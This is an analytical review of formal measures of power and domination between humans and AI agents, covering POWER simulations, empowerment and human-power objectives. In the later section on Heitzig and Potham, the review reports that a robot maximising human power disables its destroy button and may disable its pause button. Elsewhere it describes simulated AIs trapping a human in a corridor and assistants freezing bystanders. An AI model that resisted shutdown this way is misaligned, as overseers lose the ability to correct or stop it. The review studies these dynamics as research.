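Turner's post with Stavrianos left open whether agents that seek POWER disempower others, and Turner still called this an open question in his dissertation a year later. In 2026, Thorstad named three follow-ups to the original theorem but did not include the result on constant-sum games. Recent research with several agents has mostly focused on measuring people's power so that AI systems can protect it.

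*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from conditions that a measure of one person's power should satisfy. For example, the measure should depend on how attainable her goals are but not on which goals they are, and it should rise if she becomes more able to achieve a goal that was already easier for her, at the expense of a harder one. Together, the conditions imply that the measure should raise each goal's attainability to some power above 1 and add up the results. If the power is 2, someone who can achieve either of two goals with certainty scores 2, and someone with an even chance at any of four goals scores 1. Like the theorems' count of permutations, the measure does not depend on what the goals are.

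The choice of measure can change what an AI system does for people. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) compares a measure of goal attainment with empowerment. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment may choose an interface that gives her broad influence over things irrelevant to her goals, instead of one that would let her attain every goal she might have.

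*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) proves a condition under which an assistant that helps its user reduces a bystander's empowerment. The theorem compares the assistant with a reference assistant. The bystander is worse off if the assistant more often chooses actions that trade the bystander's empowerment for the user's, and the resulting loss exceeds whatever the bystander gains from other differences in the assistant's behaviour. This follows almost directly from adding up the bystander's gains and losses, but it does put a third party's loss into a theorem. The result applies to an assistant built to help a user, not to agents with arbitrary goals.

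Oberman comes closest to a general result about control passing from a person to an AI system. He proves that following more of an adviser's advice can reduce but never increase what a person can guarantee herself, whatever her goal. For example, a driver who wants to turn left can guarantee a left turn with a probability of 0.6 if she follows 40% of the advice, but only 0.46 if she follows 54%. The proof, like that of Turner and colleagues, relies on imitation. An adviser with 54% influence can imitate one with 40% by using the surplus to recommend what the driver would have done anyway. It can therefore do at least as much damage, so her worst case can't improve. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything she could do by herself. The result doesn't show how many goals would lead an adviser to seek influence.

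### What a number for each agent adds

When each agent has its own POWER, the sailor's loss can be measured. If her goals are unrelated to the agent's, her POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2 when the agent takes command of her, but no one loses POWER when the agent takes over an autopilot.

But we can't tell from her POWER alone how she lost it. Suppose she keeps control of her boat, but a rival has already occupied two of the islands, chosen at random, so she can land only on the third. Her POWER is again 1/2, as it would be if a storm had closed two harbours. We can distinguish the storm by asking whether her POWER would recover if another player changed strategy. That test doesn't separate the rival, who got to two islands first but doesn't control what she does next, from the agent who decides where she goes, because in both cases her POWER would return to 3/4 if the other player chose differently.

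The definition also takes the other players' strategies as given, so a kindly master who never interferes leaves his slave's POWER unchanged. For the same reason, it leaves out an agent's ability to determine which equilibrium the players reach. If Ann and Ben both go to the harbour, she has 2 and he has 1, whether they are following a custom or she has made him come by announcing that she will wait there whatever he does. In the comments below the post, Turner gave the example of Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver convinces the other that he will tear off his own steering wheel, her only good choice is to swerve. Turner called this a kind of power over other reasoners and treated it as outside the post's scope.

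## What do two-agent simulations of a human and an AI show?

Stavrianos and Turner's definition covers only a single round of play. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo, working at Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded, simulated a human and an AI that move around a grid over many steps. They describe the simulations in *Instrumental convergence* (2022) and two earlier posts in the series *Experiments in instrumental convergence*. They ask whether AIs that learn faster than humans will compete with them by default, and conclude that such AIs probably will, because two agents with unrelated goals tend to value opposite situations in the simulations. But this conclusion depends heavily on what the agents' goals are about.

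### How the human and the AI learn

Each agent occupies one cell of the grid. At every step, both agents simultaneously move to a neighbouring cell or stay where they are. A joint state records both positions, and each agent's reward for each joint state is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Training takes place in two stages. First the human learns the best policy for her reward function while the AI moves at random, which represents a person alone in nature before anyone has built the AI. Her policy is then frozen, and the AI learns the best policy for its own reward function against it. Harris and Suo justify this order by assuming that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that they would barely change while it learned. The order also means they don't have to choose between several Nash equilibria. They repeat both stages for many pairs of reward functions, drawn jointly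 so that the two agents' goals can be identical, unrelated or anything in between.

A single step with two moves for each agent shows what the procedure does. The first number in each cell is the human's reward and the second is the AI's:

| | AI goes up | AI goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Human goes left | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.8 |
| Human goes right | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.1 |

Against an AI that moves at random, the human expects 0.6 from going left and 0.5 from going right, so she learns to go left. The AI then learns that she always goes left, so it goes down. She gets 0.3 and the AI gets 0.8. If she had foreseen this, she would have gone right and got 0.5, but she doesn't learn again.

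POWER then averages such results over all the pairs of reward functions. Write V_H(s) for the discounted total that the human collects from joint state s when she follows her frozen policy and the AI follows its trained one, and V_A(s) for what the AI collects. With R_H and R_A for their reward functions, the definitions are

POWER_H(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over (R_H, R_A) of [ V_H(s) − R_H(s) ]

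POWER_A(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over (R_H, R_A) of [ V_A(s) − R_A(s) ]

In the main text of the posts, the human's formula also subtracts the AI's reward. This looks like a mistake, but it doesn't change the numbers because both rewards average 1/2.

The two formulas look alike but measure different things. The AI's policy is the best reply to the human's, so POWER_A measures what the AI could achieve, as in the original definition. The human's policy is out of date once the AI has learned, so POWER_H measures only what she actually gets. In the table above, she contributes 0.3 to the average, although she could have achieved 0.5. Stavrianos and Turner would have counted the best she could do against the AI's actual policy. A low POWER_H can therefore mean either that the AI has left her with poor options or that she is using good options badly.

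### Results on a small grid

The smallest simulation uses a 3 by 3 grid, on which the agents can share a cell and pass through each other. Each agent can be in any of the nine cells, so there are 81 joint states.

When the two agents have identical reward functions, they always receive the same reward at the same time. Their POWER is therefore equal in every joint state, and the correlation between the two is 1. This follows from the set-up and needed no experiment. The simulation does add something about where the POWER comes from. With the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, the human's POWER is 0.9139. With the AI in the centre and the human in a corner, it is 0.9206. She does slightly better if the AI has the good position than if she has it herself. The likely reason is that the AI knows how she will move and can plan around it, whereas she learned to move beside a partner who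 wandered at random. (Whether an AI that serves her this well also dominates her is a separate question.)

With independent reward functions, the effect of the AI's position on the human's POWER is reversed, and she now has the most when the AI is in a corner, where it has the fewest moves. She still has more POWER in the centre than in a corner. The AI also has more in the centre, and its POWER hardly depends on where the human is. Across the 81 joint states, the correlation between the agents' POWER is about −0.5. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", meaning that what is good for one agent's prospects tends to be bad for the other's even though their goals are uncorrelated.

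They then asked how similar the agents' goals must be before the negative correlation between their POWER disappears. They gave both agents the same reward function with some probability and independent ones otherwise, so that probability is also the correlation between the agents' rewards. The POWER correlation rises with the reward correlation and reaches zero when the rewards correlate at about 0.2. The researchers present this as a sign that a human would need to make a real effort at alignment just to bring the POWER correlation up to zero.

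The figure of 0.2 depends strongly, as they concede, on their way of mixing the two cases. Under this scheme, no single pair of agents has partly similar goals. At 0.2, one pair in five has identical goals and the other four have independent goals. POWER is an average over pairs, so the POWER of any joint state is one fifth of its value under identical goals plus four fifths of its value under independent goals. The threshold therefore shows what share of the AIs must be perfectly aligned to bring the average correlation to zero, not how well aligned one particular AI must be. A scheme in which every AI shared some of the human's preferences could give a different figure.

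The correlation between an AI's rewards and a person's is also a poor guide to how the AI would treat her. Suppose the AI agrees with her about almost every joint state, but its highest reward is for the state she likes least. The correlation is high, yet the AI steers toward her worst outcome. Harris and Suo point out this problem and say it rules out the coefficient for real-world use.

### A maze, and agents that block each other

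The third post places the agents in a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 joint states, and keeps their goals independent throughout. For short-sighted agents, with a discount rate of 0.1, the immediate surroundings matter most. In one pair of joint states, the human stands in the same place while the AI is either in a corridor or at a junction. The human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is in the corridor and 0.653 when it is at the junction, where it can move in more directions.

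Harris and Suo then added a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 930 joint states. An agent standing in a corridor now blocks it. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER with and without the rule:

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule makes the correlation weaker for short-sighted agents and stronger for far-sighted ones. When short-sighted agents stand next to each other, both lose moves and therefore have less POWER, which gives them a common interest in keeping apart. In the pair of joint states just described, the AI in the corridor is right beside the human. The new rule lowers her POWER in that state from 0.680 to 0.640, while her POWER with the AI at the junction hardly changes, at 0.651.

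Far-sighted agents also have a common interest of this kind, but the AI's ability to trap the human outweighs it. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and if the human is inside, the AI can shut her in by standing at the entrance. In these joint states, her POWER is low and the AI's is at its highest in the whole maze. The AI has more POWER a couple of steps from the entrance than at it, because it can still move to block the corridor but its own movements are less restricted. The effect appeared rather abruptly when the discount rate rose above about 0.9, which surprised the experimenters.

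This is the closest the simulations come to one agent having power over another in the ordinary sense. The AI can take away the human's options, and that ability adds to its own POWER, even though nobody gave it the goal of confining her. A one-agent model could have shown the AI's gain but not the human's loss.

### Why agents that never touch come into conflict

On the small grid, however, neither agent can confine or block the other. They don't use anything up, and both can occupy the best cell at once. Harris and Suo found it remarkable that conflict appeared anyway. A footnote in the third post explains that rewards belong to joint states, so each agent's goal depends partly on where the other stands. When the AI takes a step, the human faces a new set of rewards for every cell she could move to.

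A calculation for very short-sighted agents shows that this alone is enough to produce a negative correlation. As the discount rate approaches 0, only the next reward counts. The human has two moves and the AI has m, so each of her moves leads to one of m joint states, depending on what the AI does. She learned while the AI moved at random, so she picks the move whose m rewards have the higher average. The AI knows her move and picks the best of its own m rewards, which averages m/(m + 1). Its rewards are unrelated to hers, so its choice is random from her point of view.

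| AI's moves | Human's POWER | AI's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.595 | 0.750 |

The human's POWER falls as the AI's rises. When the AI has more moves available, the human is less certain what her own move will lead to, so each of her options is worth an average of several rewards instead of a single reward. These averages tend to lie closer to 1/2 than single rewards do, so the better of two averages is worth less to her than the better of two single rewards.

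Her POWER would be exactly the same in each row if the trained AI went on moving at random. What costs her POWER here is that she cares where the AI will be and can't tell. The AI isn't steering against her, and it gains nothing from her loss. The number of moves she has doesn't enter into its m/(m + 1) at all, which fits the simulations, where the AI was nearly indifferent to her position. (Harris and Suo attribute the indifference to the AI's ability to exploit her fixed policy almost perfectly.)

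The same calculation works for the whole 3 by 3 grid. Counting staying put as a move, an agent has three moves in a corner, four at an edge and five in the centre. Over all 81 joint states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.6, compared with −0.5 in the simulation. An effect of roughly this size can therefore arise between agents that look one step ahead and never touch, provided that their goals concern each other's positions.

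Now suppose that each agent cares only about its own cell. If the agents can pass through each other, the AI's position makes no difference to the human's rewards or to her moves, and the reverse is also true. Her POWER then depends only on her cell x, and can be written P(x). The AI's depends only on its cell y, and can be written Q(y). Every x occurs with every y exactly once among the joint states. The covariance, which is the numerator of the correlation, is therefore

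average over x and y of [ (P(x) − mean P) × (Q(y) − mean Q) ] = (average of P(x) − mean P) × (average of Q(y) − mean Q) = 0 × 0

The correlation is exactly zero. For short-sighted agents on the small grid, for example, the human's POWER is 3/4 in a corner, 4/5 at an edge and 5/6 in the centre, wherever the AI is. The result holds for every grid and every discount rate, even if both agents want to be in the same cell, because the cell has room for both.

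The simulations are at one end of the range between these two cases. When rewards are drawn independently for all 81 joint states, the human's position accounts on average for only a tenth of the variation in her rewards. The AI's position accounts for another tenth, and the particular combination of positions accounts for the remaining four fifths. In the maze, her own position accounts for about 3%, so she might love a cell when the AI is three steps north of it and hate it when the AI is four steps north.

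Few human goals look like this, although many involve other people. A parent wants the children home by dark, and someone sharing a building site with a powerful AI would care a lot about where it was digging. Assuming that people care only about their own position would be just as arbitrary, and a realistic model would lie somewhere between the two cases. The more weight the agents' goals put on their own cells, the closer the correlation would come to zero, as long as nothing else linked the agents.

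The rule against sharing a cell links the two agents, so the argument for a correlation of exactly zero no longer applies. Leaving out the shared cells would by itself produce a slight negative correlation, −1/30 in the maze, because an agent in a good cell keeps the other out of it. Blocked paths would then change the values in ways that only a new simulation could determine. The AI benefits from shutting the human in the dead-end corridor because its goals include her position, so being able to hold her in one place gives it more joint states to choose from. If it cared only about its own cell, this gain would probably shrink to almost nothing. It can keep her inside only by staying at the entrance, and it would stay there only if it liked the entrance best. She would then be trapped as a side effect.

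### What is the default in "misalignment by default"?

Harris and Suo describe the interactions between agents with independent goals as "quite consistently competitive". They think the phenomenon is fairly robust but allow that they could be wrong. In their simulations, it appeared on both grids, at both discount rates they report for the maze, and with and without blocking. But all of these simulations draw rewards over joint states, so they don't show what would happen without that assumption. On a grid where the agents can pass through each other, dropping the assumption removes the effect completely. Calling the agents competitive "by default" here means that nobody has made their goals similar, and it presupposes that each agent has strong and unrelated preferences about where the other is.

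The incentives behind this correlation are mostly one-sided, although correlation is symmetrical and the word "misalignment" suggests a mutual rivalry. When the agents can pass through each other, the human would gain if the AI had fewer options, but the AI would gain almost nothing from restricting her. She can't act on her incentive, because her policy was fixed before the AI started learning. Of the reported cases, only the dead-end corridor gives the AI a substantial incentive to reduce her prospects. This is the finding most relevant to the fear that AI systems would disempower people.

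A positive correlation can also mislead. The correlation weights every joint state equally, including states the agents would never reach, and a positive average can hide local conflicts. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing the building game Minecraft. The friends may be better off in mostly the same situations because they build things together, but if one of them mines a block of gold, the other can't. Harris and Suo therefore treat a negative correlation as sufficient but not necessary for competition over intermediate goals. By the calculation above, it isn't sufficient either, unless a person's uncertainty about an indifferent neighbour counts as competition.

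None of the reported results shows the agents moving towards states with more POWER. The simulations compute how much each joint state is worth to the agents on average, but an optimal agent can be more likely to choose the state with less POWER, as Turner and colleagues' counterexample showed. In a comment on the first post, Harris suggested checking whether agents gain POWER by following one along its path and recording its POWER at each step. He expected POWER to rise while the agent prepared and fall as it approached its goal, because reaching a goal leaves few options open.

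### Limits, and what became of the code

Commenters on the posts asked about situations that the procedure leaves out. One imagined two agents who want to build exactly the same house but can't see into each other's minds. Each might protect itself to make sure the house gets built, and they might end up fighting over materials despite sharing a goal. The reply was that the model reveals little about this case, because the AI knows everything relevant about the human's policy during training, and the human never considers that there might be an AI.

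Another reader asked about chess, where a strong position is valuable because it lets a player respond to whatever the opponent does. The reply again conceded a weakness: the definition could only describe a person playing against a superintelligent opponent, not two players of similar strength. The definition is meant for the limiting case, in which the AI is dominant from the start, and doesn't fit a period in which AI systems learn only somewhat faster than people and people have time to adjust. The results are therefore hard to apply to negotiation, deterrence or resistance, which all need a human who can change her behaviour once she sees what the AI is doing.

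The human's first training partner also matters. In every reported two-agent simulation, she first learned beside an AI that moved at random. In early tests, training with a partner that followed a fixed routine tended to make her easier for the trained AI to exploit. Harris and Suo report this as an anecdote, without data, and recommend a systematic study. They describe their published cases as existence proofs, chosen from hundreds of experiments, and say they are far from characterising the phenomenon in general. Their proposed extensions include rewards that are zero almost everywhere, more realistic physical contact, and a search for conditions under which the misalignment does not occur. One such condition, which they don't list, would be rewards that depend mainly on an agent's own position.

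Later in October 2022, Harris released the code as POWERplay, which includes tools for designing new environments and a function that reproduces every figure in the posts. He estimated that a graduate student with some Python experience could begin to reproduce the results within an hour and have new ones within a week. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a further study using the code.

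## Which measures register domination, and which miss it?

In Harris and Suo's maze, the human's POWER fell when the AI was able to shut her in. But if the AI had shared all her goals, her POWER could have stayed high even with the AI deciding everything. Other researchers have proposed measures that represent a second agent differently. Four versions of the boat example, with its three islands, bring out how these measures differ:

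| Case | Does the agent dominate anyone? |
|---|---|
| The agent takes over the autopilot of an empty boat | No |
| The agent takes the helm from the sailor and steers where it likes, whatever she wants | Yes |
| The agent takes the helm, but its goals are the same as hers | Yes |
| The agent could take the helm at any moment but leaves it to her | Yes |

In the last three cases she cannot stop the agent. The verdicts rest on a republican view of freedom, and someone who thinks that only interference makes people unfree would reject the last one.

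### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, the older measure that Turner and colleagues compared with POWER, in 2005. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about later states:

empowerment = highest value of I(A; S′) over all ways of choosing A

I(A; S′) is the mutual information between an action A and a later state S′, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. If each action leads with certainty to a different state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. It is 0 if all actions lead to the same state or to a random one.

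A sailor who can steer to any of three islands has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When the agent takes the helm, her actions no longer affect where the boat goes, and her empowerment drops to 0. The formula contains no goals, so this happens even if the agent wants exactly what she wants, and empowerment therefore registers the third case.

Leaving out goals has disadvantages, however. An autopilot's settings determine where a boat goes, so if a modeller treats the autopilot as an agent, its empowerment also drops from 1.58 bits to 0 when someone else takes over.

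Empowerment also misses threats. Suppose the agent leaves the sailor at the helm but threatens to burn her house down unless she obeys. She can still steer to any island, so her empowerment is at least 1.58 bits, as before. The measure depends on what her actions can bring about, not on how much harm she would suffer for taking them. Dowding's highwayman would not reduce the traveller's empowerment by making her choose between her money and her life.

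Empowerment can also strongly favour influence that is useless to a person. In an example from *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a person has four possible goals and three moves. A robot can either let her pursue these goals or give her a board of seven switches that affect none of them. She can flip one switch or none at each move, which gives her eight options, so the board provides 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Access to her goals provides only about 3.7 bits.

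### Game characters, assistants and bystanders

Researchers have used empowerment both to help a second agent and to obstruct one. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, designed an opponent for a dungeon game that has no instructions about how to fight. In the default version, the character chooses the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × its own empowerment − 0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.1 × transfer empowerment

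The formula calculates each term three moves ahead and treats the player's moves as random. The designers made a character's actions fail more often as its health declines, so wounding the player lowers the player's empowerment. Changing the weights produced opponents ranging from opportunists to "super-villains". The study was exploratory and qualitative, so it shows that the formula can produce hostile behaviour but not how reliably it does so. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Simon Colton had used a version that raised the player's empowerment, and the character behaved like a companion.

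The last term, transfer empowerment, differs from ordinary empowerment in measuring how much one agent's actions can influence what another agent later perceives. It gives the character a reason to stay close to the player even when the character can't do any harm yet. It includes influence that the agent never uses, because it is a maximum over everything the agent could do. If the agent could take the helm at any moment and the sailor can see where she lands, the agent has 1.58 bits of transfer empowerment over her, whether or not it interferes.

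But transfer empowerment also counts influence that isn't domination. A lighthouse keeper who can show the sailor a red, green or white light also has 1.58 bits over her, although she can steer wherever she likes. An agent that controls an autopilot has the same 1.58 bits if the autopilot can sense its position. Transfer empowerment measures influence on what someone perceives, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for control over her options.

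Other researchers have made a person's empowerment the objective of an AI assistant, an idea that Salge and Polani discussed at length in 2017 for a single person. *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment", 2020) reports what it describes as probably the first successful use of the idea with real people. Because calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation, the assistant used a simpler substitute. The assistant could not outperform one that knew the person's goal, but it could help when the goal was hard to infer.

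An assistant of this kind serves one person, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests what happens to a bystander. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a 5 by 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The experimenters generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant, and trained each type either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. This happened in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the type of assistant and its objective.

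Both extremes came from an assistant that could move any box and also freeze the bystander for three steps. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when it inferred the user's goal and in 27% when it maximised the user's empowerment. The experimenters suspect that the goal-inferring version treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze her to remove it. The empowerment-maximising version already expected her to move at random and planned around her. In a further test, an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment left the bystander better off in about half of the layouts where she had previously lost out, but the user earned significantly less.

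Using a random assistant as the baseline affects what counts as a loss. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moves it because the user has no reason to go there. The experimenters count this as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. If they had compared the assistant with having no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing. On the republican account, which needs no such baseline, the assistant has power over the bystander if it alone decides whether she gets out, even if it lets her out.

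### The harm a single act could do

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure power over others directly. They wanted to train teams of AI agents that keep working when one member fails or turns hostile. In their definition, agent j's power over agent i is

(what i can expect if everyone follows their policies) − (what i can expect if j first takes the action that is worst for i, and everyone then follows their policies)

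An agent can limit others' power over it by accepting a lower reward. In an example from Li and Dennis, each player can choose a risky action worth 3 or a safe one worth 2. A hostile opponent can reduce the 3 to 0 but can't affect the 2. If a player subtracts λ times the opponent's power from its reward, the risky action is worth 3 − 3λ, so the safe one is better when λ is above 1/3. Li and Dennis prove that games with such penalties always have an equilibrium. Nash's theorem does not apply directly, because the penalty depends on the players' strategies and not just on their actions. Their proof therefore uses a related game in which an adversary sometimes takes over one player for a single step, and shows that its equilibria are also equilibria of the penalized game.

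They also trained two cooks in a version of *Overcooked*. The cooks make the most soup if one of them uses a shared pot, but the other can then ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. Cooks trained only to make soup earned about 105 points, and each had a total power of more than 200 over the other during the game. With the penalty and the better of two training methods, they earned about 94 points and their power fell below 90. In another version, the wrong ingredient causes an explosion that deducts 100,000 points. The same method reduced each cook's average power from more than 100,000 to less than 150, and the cooks again earned about ten points less.

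The sailor's worst case is again the island she likes least. With uniform rewards, the definition gives the following results:

| What the agent does | What she can expect | Her worst case | Agent's power over her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the helm to her | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Steers, with the same goals as hers | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Steers, with unrelated goals | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Steers, with opposite goals | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

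The measure assigns power to both the benevolent ruler and the agent that never interferes, but none to the cruellest ruler, which is already doing its worst and so has no further harm to threaten. This suits Li and Dennis's purpose, since a team has nothing more to fear from a member that already does as much damage as it can. But as a measure of domination, it ranks the cases in the wrong order. It would give 1/2 in every row if it subtracted her worst case from the best the agent could do for her, instead of from what she can expect.

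The measure also covers only a single act. Suppose the agent needed two moves to trap the sailor. If returning to its usual policy after the first move would let her escape unharmed, its measured power over her would be 0. Li and Dennis suggest extending the definition to longer deviations.

### Counting the goals a person could attain

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose a measure of human power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that combines some advantages of POWER and empowerment. Like POWER it refers to goals, and like empowerment it uses bits:

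a person's power = log₂ of the sum, over all her possible goals g, of V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the sailor's probability of attaining goal g if she pursues it, and they suggest setting ζ to 2. Suppose she has three possible goals, one for each island. At the helm she can attain any of them, so her power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the agent is at the helm and going to the second island, she can attain only the goal for that island, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0.

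Her loss is the same whether or not the second island is the one she wants. The calculation varies her goal but keeps the agent's policy fixed, so she still loses 1.58 bits to an agent that happens to share her present goal. Switches that have nothing to do with her goals don't affect this measure, though they do affect empowerment. The measure also distinguishes her from the autopilot, provided that the modeller assigns goals only to her.

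Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase this kind of power without guessing anyone's actual goal. In a small test, a robot shared a grid with a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside so she could pass. Their method of adding up power across people also protects those who have little. Under their preferred settings, if two people have one binary choice each, no increase in one person's power can make up for taking away the other's only choice.

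But an AI system with this objective could itself become a benevolent ruler. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. They find that it will generally leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button. Being able to destroy the robot gives the person some power, but destroying it would permanently deprive her of its help. If the robot considers its help valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too.

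Their newer paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reaches much the same result. It lists a refusal to be destroyed among incentives that may be less desirable, but adds that this is unclear because they occur only when they increase human power as the measure defines it. A republican would reply that they are undesirable because the robot has removed the person's means of controlling it. Losing the button reduces her score, but the help she keeps outweighs the loss. The measure treats control over the robot as one more goal she might have, whereas on the republican account everything else she has depends on that control. The newer paper also leaves people's influence on one another's power for future research, so it does not examine domination of one person by another.

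### A ruler who shares her goals

The third case is the hardest for these measures because the sailor gets everything she wants. The agent always steers to her favourite island, so she gets 3/4 on average, the same as if she were steering herself. Multi-agent POWER is also 3/4, since it averages over pairs of goals that always agree. A measure of what she gets therefore can't show a loss.

She is safe only as long as the agent wants what she wants. In a passage that *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes, Pettit contrasts this with being "more or less invulnerable" to interference. To express the difference in numbers, we have to ask what she would get if something changed:

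| What the calculation varies | If she steers | If the agent steers |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of goals together, so that they always agree | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| The agent's goals, independently of hers | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Her goals, while the agent keeps its own | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| The agent's behaviour, which becomes the worst possible for her | 3/4 | 1/4 |

If the agent's goals changed at random, she would get 1/2, as she does under a ruler with unrelated goals. She would also get 1/2 if her own goals changed and the agent carried on as before. In both cases she would get 1/4 less than if she steered herself.

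This average measures how much depends on the agent's will, but it is a poor guide to what will happen to her. If the chance that the agent's goals will change is only 4%, she can expect 0.96 × 3/4 + 0.04 × 1/2 = 0.74, and her loss almost disappears. Kramer and Carter, whose measure of freedom uses such probabilities, would consider that result correct. For a republican, the steadiness of the agent's good will should not matter, so the average has to give equal weight to goals the agent is very unlikely to adopt.

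*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) includes a similar condition in its definition of domination. One agent dominates another if it has enough power over her information or circumstances that she chooses whatever it wants, whether or not the choice fits her own values. The benevolent ruler meets this condition if she would have steered to a different island had the ruler wanted her to. The definition doesn't provide a numerical measure, and it fits commands and manipulation better than force, because an agent that takes the helm itself doesn't need her to choose anything.

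Defenders of the benevolent ruler can reply that the table describes a poor ruler, since a good one would notice when the sailor's goals changed. Suppose the agent asks the sailor every morning where she wants to go, and always takes her there. The boat's course then varies with her goals, and her average is 3/4 again. Heitzig and Potham's measure returns to 1.58 bits, and so does her empowerment, because her answer determines where the boat goes. On this view, an agent that reliably follows her changing goals is under her control, just as an autopilot is under the control of whoever sets it.

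The reply is right that following someone's goals differs from happening to share them. But Pettit's kindly master also follows his slave's changing wishes, so the reply depends on why the agent reliably follows the sailor's goals. The sailor controls the agent if she can take back the helm whenever it stops listening. If it listens only because it currently wants to, she doesn't control it, and varying its willingness to listen would lower her average again.

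An AI system might be an intermediate case. Suppose its designers made it follow her wishes and nothing could ever change this, but she has no means of stopping it. It has the helm, so it could still take her to the wrong island, but it could never be motivated to. Whether this counts as a capacity to interfere depends on whether "could" refers only to an agent's means or also to its possible motives. If motives count too, the system does not dominate her. In practice, she would also need some way of knowing that its motives were fixed.

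The reply also assumes that the agent does not influence how her goals change. An agent that persuaded her to want the second island and then took her there would be following her goals perfectly. *The Veto Variable* raises a related problem about a human who can override an AI system but never does. It holds that what matters is "whose work the idleness is". If the system has arranged for the human never to object, her silence does not show that she controls it. The paper also notes that if an AI system could itself suffer domination, a human's unrestricted power to override it would count as domination too, but it leaves open whether an AI system could.

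### An agent that could interfere but does not

In the fourth case the sailor steers, and the agent never touches the helm. Republicans still consider her unfree, because freedom takes "more than going about life unimpeded" (*Digital Domination*, 2025). Multi-agent POWER shows no loss, just as with the kindly master, and neither does her empowerment. Both measures take the agent's actual policy as given, so they are 3/4 and 1.58 bits whether or not the agent could take over.

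Heitzig and Potham's measure is a partial exception, because people in their model plan for the worst that the AI system's commitments allow. The measure then scores them by what the system actually does. Suppose the sailor wants to reach the mainland. She can take a ferry that the system could stop but never will, or a rowing boat that the system can't interfere with and that gets there six times in ten. Planning for the worst, she rows, and her chance of arriving is 0.6. If the system makes a binding promise to leave the ferry alone, she takes the ferry, and her chance rises to 1. An AI system that maximises her power therefore has a reason to make such promises, which republicans would welcome.

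But the measure registers the agent's unused power only if that power makes her more cautious. If the ferry is her only option, she takes it, and her chance of arriving is 1 with or without the promise. Having no alternative makes her more dependent on the agent's good will, yet the measure shows no loss.

Measures based on records of behaviour have the same limitation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* describes two statistics that could help monitor how much power the users of an AI system retain: how often people attain the goals they pursue, and how many goals a typical interaction satisfies, intended or not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants. It examines each conversation separately for privacy reasons, and its definition of disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities". Such studies can reveal harm that has already occurred, but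 records of a slave whose master grants all her wishes might look just like those of a free woman. To find power that nobody has used yet, investigators would need other evidence, such as what an AI system has access to and who can revoke that access.

By contrast, Oberman's guaranteed value registers the fourth case without any assumption about caution. If the agent could take over at any moment, the value the sailor can guarantee herself is no higher than if she always obeyed it.

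### The verdicts compared

In the table below, the agent rules by taking the helm rather than by making threats. The first row measures the agent's own POWER, and each of the other rows measures either how much power the second party loses or how much power the agent has over it.

| Measure | Autopilot | Ruler with unrelated goals | Ruler with the same goals | Agent that could interfere but doesn't |
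|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-agent POWER | Agent gains 1/4 | Agent gains 1/4 | Agent gains 1/4 | Agent gains 1/4 |
| Multi-agent POWER | No loss | She loses 1/4 | No loss | No loss |
| Empowerment | Loses 1.58 bits, if treated as an agent | She loses 1.58 bits | She loses 1.58 bits | No loss |
| Transfer empowerment | 1.58 bits, if it has sensors | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Li and Dennis's power over others | None | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
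| Heitzig and Potham's human power | No loss | She loses 1.58 bits | She loses 1.58 bits, unless the ruler follows her wishes | A loss only if caution changes what she does |
| Oberman's guaranteed value | No loss | She loses 1/2 | She loses 1/2 | She loses 1/2 |

One-agent POWER includes control the agent never uses, but it has the same value for the autopilot as for the sailor. Only Li and Dennis's measure and Oberman's measure agree with the republican verdict in all four columns. Both refer to the goals of the person affected, which rules out the autopilot, and both consider what the other agent could do to her rather than what it actually does.

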